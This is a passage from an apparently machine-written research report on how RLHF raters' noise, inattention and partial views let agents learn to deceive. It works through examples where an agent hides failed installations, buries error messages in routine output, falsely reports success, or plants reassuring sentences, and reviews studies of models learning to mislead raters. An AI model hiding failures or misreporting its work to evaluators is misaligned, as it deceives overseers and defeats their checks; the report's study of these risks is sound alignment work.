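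Many kinds of noise in the evaluator's choices don't change how the learner ranks the logs. If the learner compares every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks the logs by how often they win overall. A log that looks more valuable wins more often against every rival, provided that the chance of winning always rises with the difference in value. The threshold of 5/(5 + r) therefore depends on an averaging evaluator who tends to choose the log that looks more valuable, not on the logistic formula. However, a β that differs between comparisons can change which log wins most often overall, which matters for raters whose effort varies.

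When a decision depends on the sizes of reward gaps, the assumed choice curve matters even if the evaluator sees everything. In a simple example, the evaluator compares three runs that it can tell apart: a successful installation (11), stopping after the drivers (1) and a visible failure (−4). An attempt is worth making when its probability of success, p, is above 1/3. The evaluator answers at random 10% of the time, an allowance that Christiano and colleagues built into their formula, but the learner uses the Boltzmann formula without this allowance. If β = 1 and all three pairs are compared equally often, the learner infers that success beats stopping by about 2.3 and that stopping beats failure by about 2.2, when the true gaps are 10 and 5. The random answers keep every win rate below 95%, so the two gaps look almost the same size. The learner therefore favors an attempt only when p is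 above 0.49. At p = 0.4 it would have the agent stop, for a return of 1, although an attempt is worth 2 (calculated for this report).

A wrong assumption about noise can cause a loss even when, as in that example, nothing is hidden and the agent misleads nobody. The loss occurs in decisions under risk, where the agent must weigh a large gain against a smaller loss.

A rater's choice may also depend on something other than value, such as a liking for tidy logs. If a log without error messages gets a bonus of t, hiding is favored below a threshold of (5 + t)/(5 + r). At r = 5, a bonus of 2 raises this threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 (calculated for this report). The first prediction still holds with a fixed bonus, because the learner absorbs the bonus into the log's score. A preference that depends on the pair is harder to handle. Seeing an explicit error in one log may remind the rater to ask what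 the other log leaves out, so the silent log does worse against a visible failure than its record against other logs would suggest. Then no single score per log reproduces the choices, and the result depends on which pairs the raters compare.

### Whether Boltzmann choice is an optimistic assumption

Lang and colleagues call Boltzmann choice an optimistic assumption. If they are right, the harm in practice is at least as great as the theory predicts.

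Their main support is a small example in which no way of choosing leads to the best policy. An agent has three actions, a, b and c. The evaluator can't tell the results of b and c apart, but recognizes the result of a. Action c normally produces the best result, but sometimes produces the result of a instead. As made-up numbers, suppose the results of a, b and c are worth 0, 1 and 10, and c produces the result of a 10% of the time. Choosing c is then worth 9 on average.

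Since b and c look the same, the learner has to give their results the same score. If that score is higher than the score for a, the agent chooses b, because b produces the good-looking result every time and c only 90% of the time. If the score for a is higher, the agent chooses a. If the scores are equal, the three actions tie. Training therefore never makes c the preferred action, whether the evaluator reasons well or chooses at random.

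This strong result about partial views rules out the possibility that the failures Lang and colleagues describe are an artifact of the Boltzmann formula, and that raters who think differently would fix them. But every evaluator fails in this example, so the result doesn't compare Boltzmann evaluators with others. It therefore can't establish that the Boltzmann assumption is optimistic, which would require showing that other evaluators do no better.

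Some evaluators who are not Boltzmann-rational do better in the installation task. At p = 0.5, r = 1 and p_H = 0.7, an evaluator who averages over the possible explanations gets an agent that hides failures, with a loss of 0.5. An evaluator who acts on the most likely explanation gets an agent that logs honestly, with no loss. So the expectation that departures from Boltzmann rationality make outcomes worse is false as a universal claim, if "Boltzmann-rational" includes averaging, as it does in Lang and colleagues' model.

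Acting on the likeliest explanation can also cause hiding, and the loss is then larger than the loss it prevents in the opposite case. At r = 45 and p_H = 0.3, the averaging evaluator values the silent log at −14 and gets honest logging. The evaluator who acts on the likeliest explanation assumes that the agent stopped, values the log at 1, and gets an agent that hides its failures, which leads to a loss of 22.5. In general, hiding loses (1 − p)r relative to honest logging. Acting on the likeliest explanation can prevent hiding only when r is below 5, so at p = 0.5 the loss it prevents is less than 2.5. It can cause hiding only when r is above 5, and then the loss at p = 0.5 is more than 2.5 and has no upper limit (all calculated for this report).

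Two of the other rules, shrinking large losses and ignoring what is missing, support Lang and colleagues because they never make hiding harder than averaging does. But assuming the worst never does worse than averaging in this task, and often does better. Probably few hurried raters read logs that way, though that is a guess about psychology. The optimistic reading therefore holds up fairly well as a rough expectation about the size of the harm, but it should not be used as a lower limit.

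Chan and colleagues give a different reason for doubt in their work on how much a person's behavior reveals about what they want. They found that a perfectly rational person was not the easiest to learn from, contrary to their expectation. They used simulated people because researchers cannot give a human subject one particular bias or check inferred values against the subject's true ones. Each simulated person acted in a small random task with ten states and two actions per state, and had one of 64 possible sets of values. A learner that knew exactly how the person made decisions watched up to 30 steps and calculated the probability of each set.

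Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and Boltzmann noise, each at several strengths. For every kind except the formula that shrinks gains and losses, the learner did better at one or more strengths than it did with a rational person. Over-optimism at the right strength helped most.

In a driving simulation, a driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whether or not speed matters much to them, so the maneuver reveals almost nothing about their values. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges if speed matters little, but swerves off the road to overtake if it matters a lot. Watching the three-step driver removed about half of the learner's initial uncertainty about the driver's values, compared with less than 1% for the seven-step driver.

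Similarly, in comparisons, an evaluator who always picked the better log would reveal the order of the returns but not the distances between them, so some noise in the choices helps the learner estimate those distances. The choices also depend on how the evaluator treats missing information. If the evaluator assumes the worst, it values the silent log at −4 − r, and a learner that knows this can infer r without knowing p_H. If the evaluator ignores what is missing, the choices contain no information about r (derived in this report).

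In principle, departures from rationality don't always make learning worse. But they help only a learner that models the person correctly, and ordinary RLHF assumes everyone makes Boltzmann-rational choices. When Chan and colleagues' learner assumed this about people with other biases, it could do worse than if it had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. This favors Lang and colleagues' expectation for RLHF as developers practice it, though the simulated people performed tasks rather than comparing finished runs.

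### Letting reliability vary with the bias in a choice

If a fixed β is wrong, one remedy is to set it separately for each comparison. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* does this with a second language model as a judge. The judge estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and the learner sets

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspected bias at which β falls to one half, and k controls how sharply it falls. In the main experiment θ was 0.4 and k was 30, which makes the formula almost a switch. A choice with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. Three biased labels at 0.5 then pull on the reward model with a combined initial weight of 0.14, against 0.95 for one sound label at 0.3 (calculated here).

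The larger of two datasets has about 29,000 multiple-choice cases covering 29 biases. For each case, the researchers paired a sound answer with one that a biased person would give, and simulated the raters by marking the biased answer as preferred most of the time. They trained a reward model on these labels, then trained a small open model, Mistral-7B, to score well on it. Before this training, Mistral-7B gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

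| Biased labels for each sound label | Sound answers with β fixed at 1 | Sound answers with β set by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With a fixed β, the model learned the bias almost perfectly once most labels were biased. Other fixed values and random values did no better. Training produced what the simulated raters rewarded, consistent with the first prediction. Setting β according to the judge reversed the outcome, even when five out of six labels were wrong.

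The method works where another model, the judge, can already recognize the mistake, and otherwise does little. The researchers used 20 labeled examples per bias to find the biases on which the judge was systematically backwards, and flipped its scores for those. After this correction, the judge picked out the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs. For the 21 biases on which it was more than 85% accurate, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the share was at most one point higher.

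A test on the smaller dataset (205 questions, 21 of them for testing) compared two things the judge might look at, the question and the rater's answer. When β depended only on how likely the question was to provoke a bias, 9.4% of the trained model's answers were sound, about the same as with a fixed β (9.9%). When β depended on the answer the rater chose, 54.6% were sound. Raters can still label a hard question correctly, and those labels are especially useful.

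This also means that the method is no longer a model of how people choose. In the Boltzmann formula, the probabilities of choosing A and choosing B add up to 1. If β is 0.95 when the rater picks A and 0.05 when the rater picks B, then for a gap of 1 in A's favor they add up to 1.21 (calculated here). β is better understood here as a weight on each label. A weight can reduce a wrong label's influence but not reverse it, so if every rater makes the same mistake on a question, the learner has no correct label to learn from. The experiments with fixed ratios always included one correct label per question.

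The method would help with hidden failures for some raters but not others. If a rater overlooked the missing CUDA line, a judge that reads the same logs could notice the mistake and give that label less weight. But at p_H = 0.7 and r = 1, an evaluator who notices the gap and averages correctly still prefers the silent log. The judge would have no reason to discount that label, because the evaluator made no reasoning error, and the agent still learns to hide its failures.

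## Time pressure and limited attention

The standard model gives every comparison the same inverse temperature β, as if raters read every pair of logs equally carefully. A rater with three minutes to compare two logs of several hundred lines will read some parts closely and skip others. RLHF can learn a wrong reward from such a rater's labels even when every relevant fact is on the screen.

### Close calls and hidden differences

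Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, replaces the fixed β with one that can differ from pair to pair. The model works with log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), which are 0 when a rater chooses either option half the time and about 2.2 when the rater chooses the first option 90% of the time. For a comparison between A and B,

log-odds of choosing A = η + β × (G(A) − G(B)).

The difference in brackets is what the rater would find after weighing everything relevant. The attention multiplier β is small when that difference takes effort to notice, and it is never negative. The default η covers influences on the choice that don't depend on value, such as the order of the options or a preference for neat formatting. If η is 0 and β is the same for all pairs, the formula reduces to the Boltzmann formula.

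The equation is based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the effort of gathering information. In the theory, β is one divided by that effort, so β is halved for a rater who needs twice as much effort to read a log. Xing treats the theory as motivation because the equation follows from it exactly only under special conditions. When those conditions don't hold, the equation is an assumption about how raters choose.

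In this model, a near-even split can mean that the options are close in value, or that they are far apart and most raters missed the difference. Suppose raters choose one log over another 52% of the time and have no default. The log-odds are 0.08, which fits a value gap of 0.08 with β = 1 and a gap of 5 with β = 0.016 equally well (calculated here). A Bradley-Terry learner always infers a small gap. When the gap is actually large, Xing considers this the dangerous mistake for alignment, because a fluent but subtly misleading answer, or a plan with delayed risks, differs from a good one in the ways that hurried people overlook.

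More labels help only slowly when β is small, because the information each label carries about the value gap shrinks with the square of β. If two logs differ in value by 5, a learner needs at least 14 labels at β = 0.1 and about 1,300 at β = 0.01 to tell which is better with at most a 5% chance of error (calculated here from Xing's lower bound). No number of labels is enough at β = 0.

Because β can't be negative, inattention alone never makes most raters prefer the worse of two logs, but only moves the split toward 50–50. Most raters will choose the worse log only if a default favors it or, as in Lang and colleagues' model, they have a false belief about what happened. With enough labels and no defaults, inattention is therefore harmless when raters compare a single pair, but it can do harm when there are three items.

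### A wrong ranking from correct majorities

A Bradley-Terry model predicts log-odds from differences between scores, so if the log-odds of A beating B are 1 and those of B beating C are 2, the log-odds of A beating C must be 3. More generally, the log-odds around any closed loop of comparisons must sum to zero. Xing shows that this cycle condition is also sufficient. If it holds for every loop, one set of scores reproduces all the choice probabilities, and those scores are unique up to an added constant.

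A single β for all pairs passes the test, since it multiplies every gap by the same factor. A default passes too if it amounts to a fixed bonus for each item. If β differs between pairs, the sums generally aren't zero.

Xing's example has three items, A, B and C, with true values 2, 1 and 0. It has no defaults, and ε is a small positive number.

| Pair | True gap | Attention multiplier | Log-odds of choosing the better item | Share choosing the better item at ε = 0.4 |
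|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | ε | ε | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 88% |

In every pair, most raters choose the better item. But the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε, so no set of scores fits. The learner still returns the scores that fit best. To find them, set C's score to 0 and call the other two x and y. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best fit matches each item's predicted number of wins to its actual number. For small log-odds, the chance of winning is close to 1/2 plus a quarter of the log-odds, so the conditions for A and B become

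(x − y) + x = ε + ε

(y − x) + y = −ε + 5ε.

The solution is x = 8ε/3 and y = 10ε/3. The learner ranks B above A, although A is worth twice as much and wins their direct comparison.

The reversal also occurs without the approximation. At ε = 0.4, the exact scores are 0.98 for A and 1.11 for B (calculated here). B comes first because raters easily see that it is better than C. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins about 120 times (60 against B and 60 against C), and B wins about 128 times (40 against A and 88 against C).

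Something like this could happen with installation logs. Suppose A is a complete log of several hundred lines, while B and C are short logs that differ in one prominent line. Raters spot the difference between B and C at once, but they have to read A to find out why it is better than either. An agent trained on their choices would learn to write short logs, even though most raters prefer the long log when they compare it with a short one.

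The result also depends on how often the raters see each pair. If they compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs, the fit ranks A first again, even though their values and attention are the same (derived here for small ε).

This example is a problem for the first prediction, that training selects what looks good, because the choices can't be explained by assigning each item a single apparent value. Most people who compare A and B think A looks better, but training selects B. The prediction holds only if "looks good" means winning most often across whatever mix of pairs the developers collected.

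Nothing in the example is hidden from the raters, and none of them holds a false belief, so B has not deceived anyone. The learned scores still overstate B relative to A, so the loss meets the definition of inflation or overjustification, depending on where the scale starts. A more sophisticated learning algorithm would not necessarily do better with the same labels, because choices alone cannot separate value from the effects of attention and defaults.

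### How hurry moves the threshold for hiding

Hurry that lowers β equally for every comparison can also change what an agent learns if it is combined with a default, because the combination changes which log scores highest. Without the default, the equal reduction only rescales the scores.

For raters who average over the possible explanations, as shown earlier, a bonus of t for logs without error messages raises the threshold for hiding to (5 + t)/(5 + r). Suppose now that a mild liking for such logs adds a fixed amount b to the log-odds. On the scale of value this is a bonus of b/β, so hiding pays as long as

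p_H < (5 + b/β) / (5 + r).

With r = 5 and b = 0.2, a rater has only a weak preference for tidy logs, choosing the tidier of two equally good ones 55% of the time. By our calculation, the threshold for a careful rater with β = 1 is 0.52, close to the original 0.5. It rises to 0.70 at β = 0.1 and reaches 1 at β = 0.04, where hiding is rewarded at any level of suspicion short of certainty. The preference for tidy logs is the same in each case, but a hurried rater, with a lower β, gives less weight to the difference in value that would otherwise outweigh it.

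Below β = 0.04, hiding a failure benefits the agent even if the rater has all the evidence of it. The agent could then leave its error messages in the log among thousands of lines of routine output instead of discarding them, provided that this log looks tidier than one that ends with the error. The third prediction, that the threshold for hiding can be computed, therefore still holds when hurry is uniform, although the threshold shifts. But computing it requires β and b as well as p_H and r, and developers rarely know β or b.

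### Evidence that attention varies

Xing looked for broken cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs reduced the dataset from 57,477 comparisons between 64 models to 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. Xing found that a single score per model could not represent 4.2% of the variation in log-odds. Random voting noise also produces some broken cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. The share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and was at least as high as the real one in about 0.8% of them (p = 0.008).

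The finding held up when Xing required 50 or 200 votes per pair instead of 100. It weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and lost significance when Xing also included rarely compared pairs. Xing also warns that the votes pool many prompts and people, which can create cycles even when raters are paying attention, and that the website chose which pairs to show. The finding is therefore decent evidence against a single score per model, but only weak evidence that limited attention is the reason.

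The effect is also small. In the three-item example, the share that no score can represent is 31% (calculated here), so the Arena ranking is probably much less distorted. But averaging over prompts may hide larger cycles on particular prompts. A low share also wouldn't prove the scores right, since a consistent preference for long answers creates no cycles.

For direct evidence on attention, Xing used an older experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the true gap between the options, measured on a scale from 0 to 3. The participants' sensitivity to that gap, which corresponds to β, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. At a gap of 1, the least sensitive person would be right about 61% of the time and the most sensitive about 94% (calculated here). This sixfold spread in sensitivity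 includes differences in eyesight and skill as well as attention.

A single choice in this task gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better and almost none (0.0001 bits) about how much better. Response times gave 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, as people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars tied and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. That is still little information per choice, but it comes from a source other than the label. Looking at one bar for an extra second was associated with a rise of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full step in quality, though people may also look longer at what they are about to choose.

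Results from preference data are mixed on whether response times can improve reward models. Several methods use the drift-diffusion model, in which people gather evidence until it favors one option strongly enough, so strong preferences produce quick answers. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses this model and reports clear gains over choices alone on image preferences. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) reports that using response times removed a bias in estimates of a group's average preference, both in simulations and in data on choices between earlier and later rewards.

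Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested response times as a signal of preference strength on MultiPref, a dataset of language-model answers labeled by 227 crowdworkers, and found them useless. They suspect that the extra questions each worker had to answer, such as written justifications, added noise to the timing. Agreement among the four people who labeled each pair worked better and raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 points. Response times may also fail to reveal hidden differences in long logs, because a rater who skims two logs and notices nothing may answer as quickly as one who sees an obvious winner.

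### Raters who approved more wrong answers after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, ran the best-known experiment on raters under time pressure. They trained small language models on two tasks with known right answers and asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, a model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct judgments.

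Wen and colleagues trained with automated rewards rather than these raters' judgments. For reading, they used two reward models, one based on earlier human judgments of similar arguments and one based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem, because raters in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

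| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Approval of wrong outputs, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, earlier judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely rose in any of the three settings. The last column compares the same problems before and after training, and includes only those the model got wrong both times.

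The raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs. In the reading task they used their full three minutes on both models. In the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test that a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first test. When Wen and colleagues trained on true correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

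In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found serious problems in the reading task. The training program cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, while training strongly encouraged it to be persuasive.

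Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three settings, which used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model that could handle longer texts, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original it had stayed near 50%. They did not repeat the human study or the other reading setting. They found milder cuts in the programming task, affecting about a third of the problem descriptions, and did not retrain the model.

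Wen and colleagues replied that the limits on the reward model were deliberate, since hurried people can't check long articles either. That fairly describes some real labeling, but their paper hadn't mentioned these limits and had presented the setup as standard practice. The figures in the table remain good evidence that people under time pressure approve many wrong outputs, and that outputs can become more convincing without becoming more correct. The reading results are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The programming results are stronger evidence, although the reward there was a stand-in for human judgment.

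The experiment's outcome resembles deceptive inflation relative to the model before training, because raters' approval rose both overall and for wrong outputs. But Lang and colleagues derive inflation from facts that the evaluator cannot see. These raters had the passage, or the program and a way to run it, and with enough time they could have checked everything relevant. The formal model assumes that an evaluator who sees a whole run values it correctly, and such an evaluator would not have approved the wrong answers. The experiment therefore shows what happens when this assumption fails under time pressure.

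The training signal itself was based on partial information. A reward model without the passage can't distinguish a real quotation from an invented one, and two easy tests reveal little about a program. The jump to 72% accuracy with full passages fits the theory on this point. In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result.

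Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limits or measure what raters suspected, so their study can't identify a threshold for hiding or show how many of the false approvals a longer time limit would have prevented.

### Reading time, effort and fatigue

Real raters can take anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes per comparison. The contractors who watched short video clips for Christiano and colleagues answered in three to five seconds. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds on average to choose between two long answers to a difficult question. When they also marked the good and bad passages, the average rose only to 455 seconds, presumably because reading took most of the time.

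*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the responses they compared and found that they tended to skip the later part, especially in the response they rejected. In an installation log, they could therefore miss an error that ends the run, since it is likely to appear near the end. Annotators who read less did not disagree more, but raters who all skip the same lines will agree with one another and miss the same error. Volunteers may read even less. The French government's public comparison site, described in *compar:IA* (2026), warns that some users may vote without reading both answers carefully and rely on length, tone or formatting.

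The developer also cannot see how hard a rater tries. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, describe a low-effort rater as either answering some comparisons at random and the rest properly, or responding more weakly to every difference in value, as with a lower β. Random answers, unlike a uniformly lower β, can make an agent too cautious about a worthwhile gamble.

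Developers can check raters' effort with golden questions, which are comparisons whose right answer they already know, and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. Liu and colleagues show mathematically why this works less well than ordinary statistics suggests. As the number of golden questions grows, a diligent rater becomes almost certain to pass, and can then put in less effort while only slightly reducing the chance of a bonus. In an experiment with 90 raters, golden questions that looked like ordinary comparisons separated accurate from inaccurate raters better than obvious checks such as "Please select the first option".

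Golden questions need clear answers, and Liu and colleagues choose them by how certain an existing reward model is about the answer. This limits how useful golden questions are against hidden failures, because a rater who reads just enough to get the clear cases right will earn the bonus and can still miss an error deep in a log.

Fatigue also changes how raters label over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, as positive, negative or neutral. The students' chance-corrected agreement, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of them increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests they were labeling without much thought.

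The students' labeling speed was a poor guide to the quality of their labels. They sped up most between the first two batches, but their agreement held steady. It fell most sharply later, after their pace had leveled off. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time all three labeled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when they did so within a minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. Because labeling was also more spread out in the later batches, the effects of fatigue and scheduling are hard to separate. Three students labeling tweets are also too small a sample to support much of a conclusion about RLHF.

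People also give inconsistent answers when they repeat a comparison. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot answers after three days and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If every comparison were equally hard and the two choices were independent, participants would be choosing their usual favorite about 80% of the time (calculated here). The Boltzmann formula can account for this much noise if it is random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the noise often isn't random. In two RLHF datasets, raters' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, and removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. More labels from the same raters would not average out such errors.

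In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) give the evaluator an inner state that the learner can't observe, such as amusement, frustration or confidence that a text is developing sensibly. The state changes as the evaluator reads and affects the feedback. They prove that a learner can replace the unseen state with its average given the run so far, without changing any policy's value. This result covers a rater annoyed by a confusing log, but not one tired from the previous two hundred logs, since that tiredness depends on the work schedule rather than the run.

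Guidelines and tools can recover some of the lost attention. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), labels from annotators who saw only the conversation and two responses improved a reward model's average score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had guidelines and notes on what to look for, and 3.2 points when they had search engines and other language models to help them check the responses.

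## When what the evaluator sees is not fixed

In the standard model, the same run always produces the same log, the agent never comments on its own work, and the evaluator interprets a silent log the same way every time. Real labeling can differ in all of these ways. One rater opens a second log file that another skips. Agents usually end a task with a summary of what they did. Raters learn over time how an agent tends to behave, and some assistants choose which lines a person sees.

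### Logs that vary by chance

Suppose the agent hides a failed CUDA installation, but a system log that raters sometimes open still records the failure. Let q be the chance that a rater finds it. With p_H = 0.3 and r = 5, a rater who sees only the silent log estimates the run's return at −2, and one who finds the failure estimates it at −9. The observed return therefore averages −2 − 7q. Leaving the failure visible gives −4, so hiding it gives a lower average observed return once q exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.

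RLHF does not recover this average. The learner knows only how often raters prefer one run to the other, and that frequency mixes two kinds of comparison. At β = 1, raters who see the silent log prefer it to a visible failure 88% of the time, while those who find the hidden failure prefer it 0.7% of the time. If q = 0.35, the hidden failure wins with probability

0.65 × 0.881 + 0.35 × 0.007 = 0.575.

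Inverting the Boltzmann formula gives ln(0.575/0.425), a gap of about 0.30 in favor of hiding. The average of the two apparent gaps is 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 5 = −0.45, which favors honest logging. The learner therefore gets the sign wrong, and it continues to favor hiding until q reaches 0.44 (calculated for this report). This happens because the logarithm and the average can't be interchanged, as Lang and colleagues note in a footnote to their derivation.

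The error comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. Raters who find the failure already reject the run 99.3% of the time, so making the failure worse barely changes their choices. At r = 45 and p_H = 0.05, raters would deter hiding once they found 5% of hidden failures if the average determined their choices, but their actual choices deter it only once they find 46%. Noisier raters do better. At r = 5 and β = 0.1, the relevant part of the curve is almost straight, and the threshold for q falls back to 0.29, compared with 0.5 for perfectly consistent raters (all figures calculated here).

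As with uneven attention, training favors runs that win comparisons often, and these may not have the highest average apparent value.

If developers record which log each rater saw, the fix is simple. The learner can score the logs instead of the runs and then average the scores, which gives the correct value of −2 − 7q. Lang and colleagues point out that the learner can have this information when a program produces the observations. The average will still reflect any false belief behind the −2.

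If nobody records what the rater saw, a learner that knows the probabilities can sometimes undo the mixing. In an example from the same paper, two results are worth −1 and 2, and an evaluator sees only a check that identifies the result correctly two times out of three. The evaluator starts from even odds, so it values a result at 0 when the check indicates the worse one and at 1 when the check indicates the better one. It then prefers the worse result in 42% of comparisons, from which ordinary RLHF would infer a gap of 0.31. A learner that knows the check's error rate and the evaluator's beliefs can recover the true gap of 3. If the check were right only half the time, its readings would contain no information, and the learner could not recover the gap.

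### Agents that report on their own work

Lang and colleagues leave an agent's own reports out of their model, but the reports can be added without changing the algebra by counting their text as part of the state. Writing a report is then an action like any other, and the evaluator has a separate belief and apparent value for each combination of log and report.

For example, suppose the evaluator reads only a final report, in which the agent states that CUDA installed or that it failed. When the report claims success, the evaluator gives probability d to a concealed failure. The claim then looks worth 11(1 − d) − (4 + r)d, while an admitted failure is worth −4. After a failed installation, lying therefore pays as long as

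d < 15 / (15 + r).

At r = 5 this threshold is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for hiding a failure by silence (calculated for this report). A false claim remains worthwhile at a higher level of suspicion than silence does because an evaluator who believes it credits the agent with a success worth 11, while one who trusts a silent log credits it only with the drivers, worth 1. If people mind being lied to, the extra penalty adds to r, so a penalty of 10 would lower the threshold from 0.75 to 0.5.

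False reports appear in training. Li and colleagues trained three small language models to answer questions and gave them a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answer. All three learned to use the tool on almost every question. In 5–15% of cases, they also presented its output as the result of an ordinary web search, which they had almost never done before training. Because the models were rewarded for task success, this is only weak evidence that they learned to misreport because an evaluator trusted their reports.

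The same researchers also had agents play professionals with a secret motive or a past mistake. A user asked about it, and a reward model scored the agent's reply. Ordinary training raised the rate of deceptive replies from 88% to 93% in one model but lowered it from 81% to 77% and from 69% to 31% in the other two. So a reward based on the reply alone doesn't always increase deception, even when the agent has something to hide.

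Adding reports to the state does not account for persuasion that changes how the evaluator reads other logs. Suppose a report says, "This installer prints nothing if CUDA is already present." If this sentence affects only how raters read the log that contains it, that log has its own p_H. But raters compare two logs at a time and may read dozens in a day. If the sentence lowers a rater's suspicion of every silent log from 0.7 to 0.3, the apparent value of a silent log without the sentence rises from −6 to −2, above that of a visible failure. This happens only for raters who have already read the sentence elsewhere, so the log has no single apparent value for the learner to find.

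It's unclear how strongly training would reward this kind of persuasion. The reassuring sentence raises the ratings of other silent runs as much as the rating of the run that contains it, so comparing these runs wouldn't favor the sentence. An agent that included it in every report would still benefit, because raters would come to trust all its silent logs. Reports can also change what people want, for instance by convincing them that they never needed CUDA. The true return G then changes too, so overestimation and underestimation errors can't be measured against a fixed value.

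### Evaluators who learn what the agent does

J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the agent's policy and reasons correctly from each log. Lang and colleagues prove this by averaging twice. For each log, the evaluator's estimate is the average return of the runs that could have produced it, weighted by how often the policy produces them. Averaging these estimates over all the logs gives the average return over all the runs, which is J.

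This result gives ordinary RLHF only limited protection, because developers collect comparisons while the evaluator holds one belief, then search for a better policy with the resulting scores held fixed. When p = 0.2 and r = 5, the best policy is to stop after the drivers. If the agent does this and the evaluator knows it, a silent log never hides an error, and its score of 1 is correct. With the scores fixed at that belief, attempting CUDA with error messages switched off looks worth 0.2 × 11 + 0.8 × 1 = 3, though its true value is −5. Training therefore moves away from the best policy. Once the evaluator learns of the change, a silent log looks worth −9, and training moves to normal logging, which looks best at −1 (calculated here).

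So training can fail to settle on the best policy even if the evaluator knows the current policy in every round. In Lang and colleagues' result, J_obs equals J only if the evaluator's belief changes with each candidate policy, which would require new comparisons for every candidate.

The outcome over many rounds depends on how much raters remember. In another worked example, p = 0.5 and r = 5, 1% of runs stop early by accident, and raters learn after each round which silent logs hid a failure. If they judge by the latest round alone, the agent alternates between hiding and honesty. After a round of hiding, raters have learned that 98% of silent logs hid a failure, so honest logging earns the higher rating. After an honest round, they have learned that none did, so hiding earns the higher rating again. The average true value over one cycle of two rounds is about 2.25, compared with 3.5 for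 constant honesty.

Raters who remember every round do much better. A single round of hiding adds so many bad silent logs to their record that about 50 honest rounds must pass before hiding has an advantage again. If training instead moves in small steps and raters keep up, neither policy has an advantage when half of all silent logs come from attempts where the agent hid a failure, which happens when it hides on about 2% of attempts. The threshold 5/(5 + r) remains useful, but it now describes the mix of silent logs at which hiding loses its advantage, rather than a fixed level of suspicion.

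This assumes that raters find out what happened behind the silent logs, which usually takes an audit. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) proves that a person could also stay calibrated without an audit. Someone can predict each new policy if they know how the task works, the agent's initial policy, and the rule by which training updates that policy. In the installation task, that person would foresee that a trusting evaluator teaches the agent to hide, and would distrust silent logs from the next round on. No rater can do this calculation for a large language model, but many could understand that training rewards clean logs, so a clean log is weaker evidence than it used to be.

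### Assistants that choose what to show

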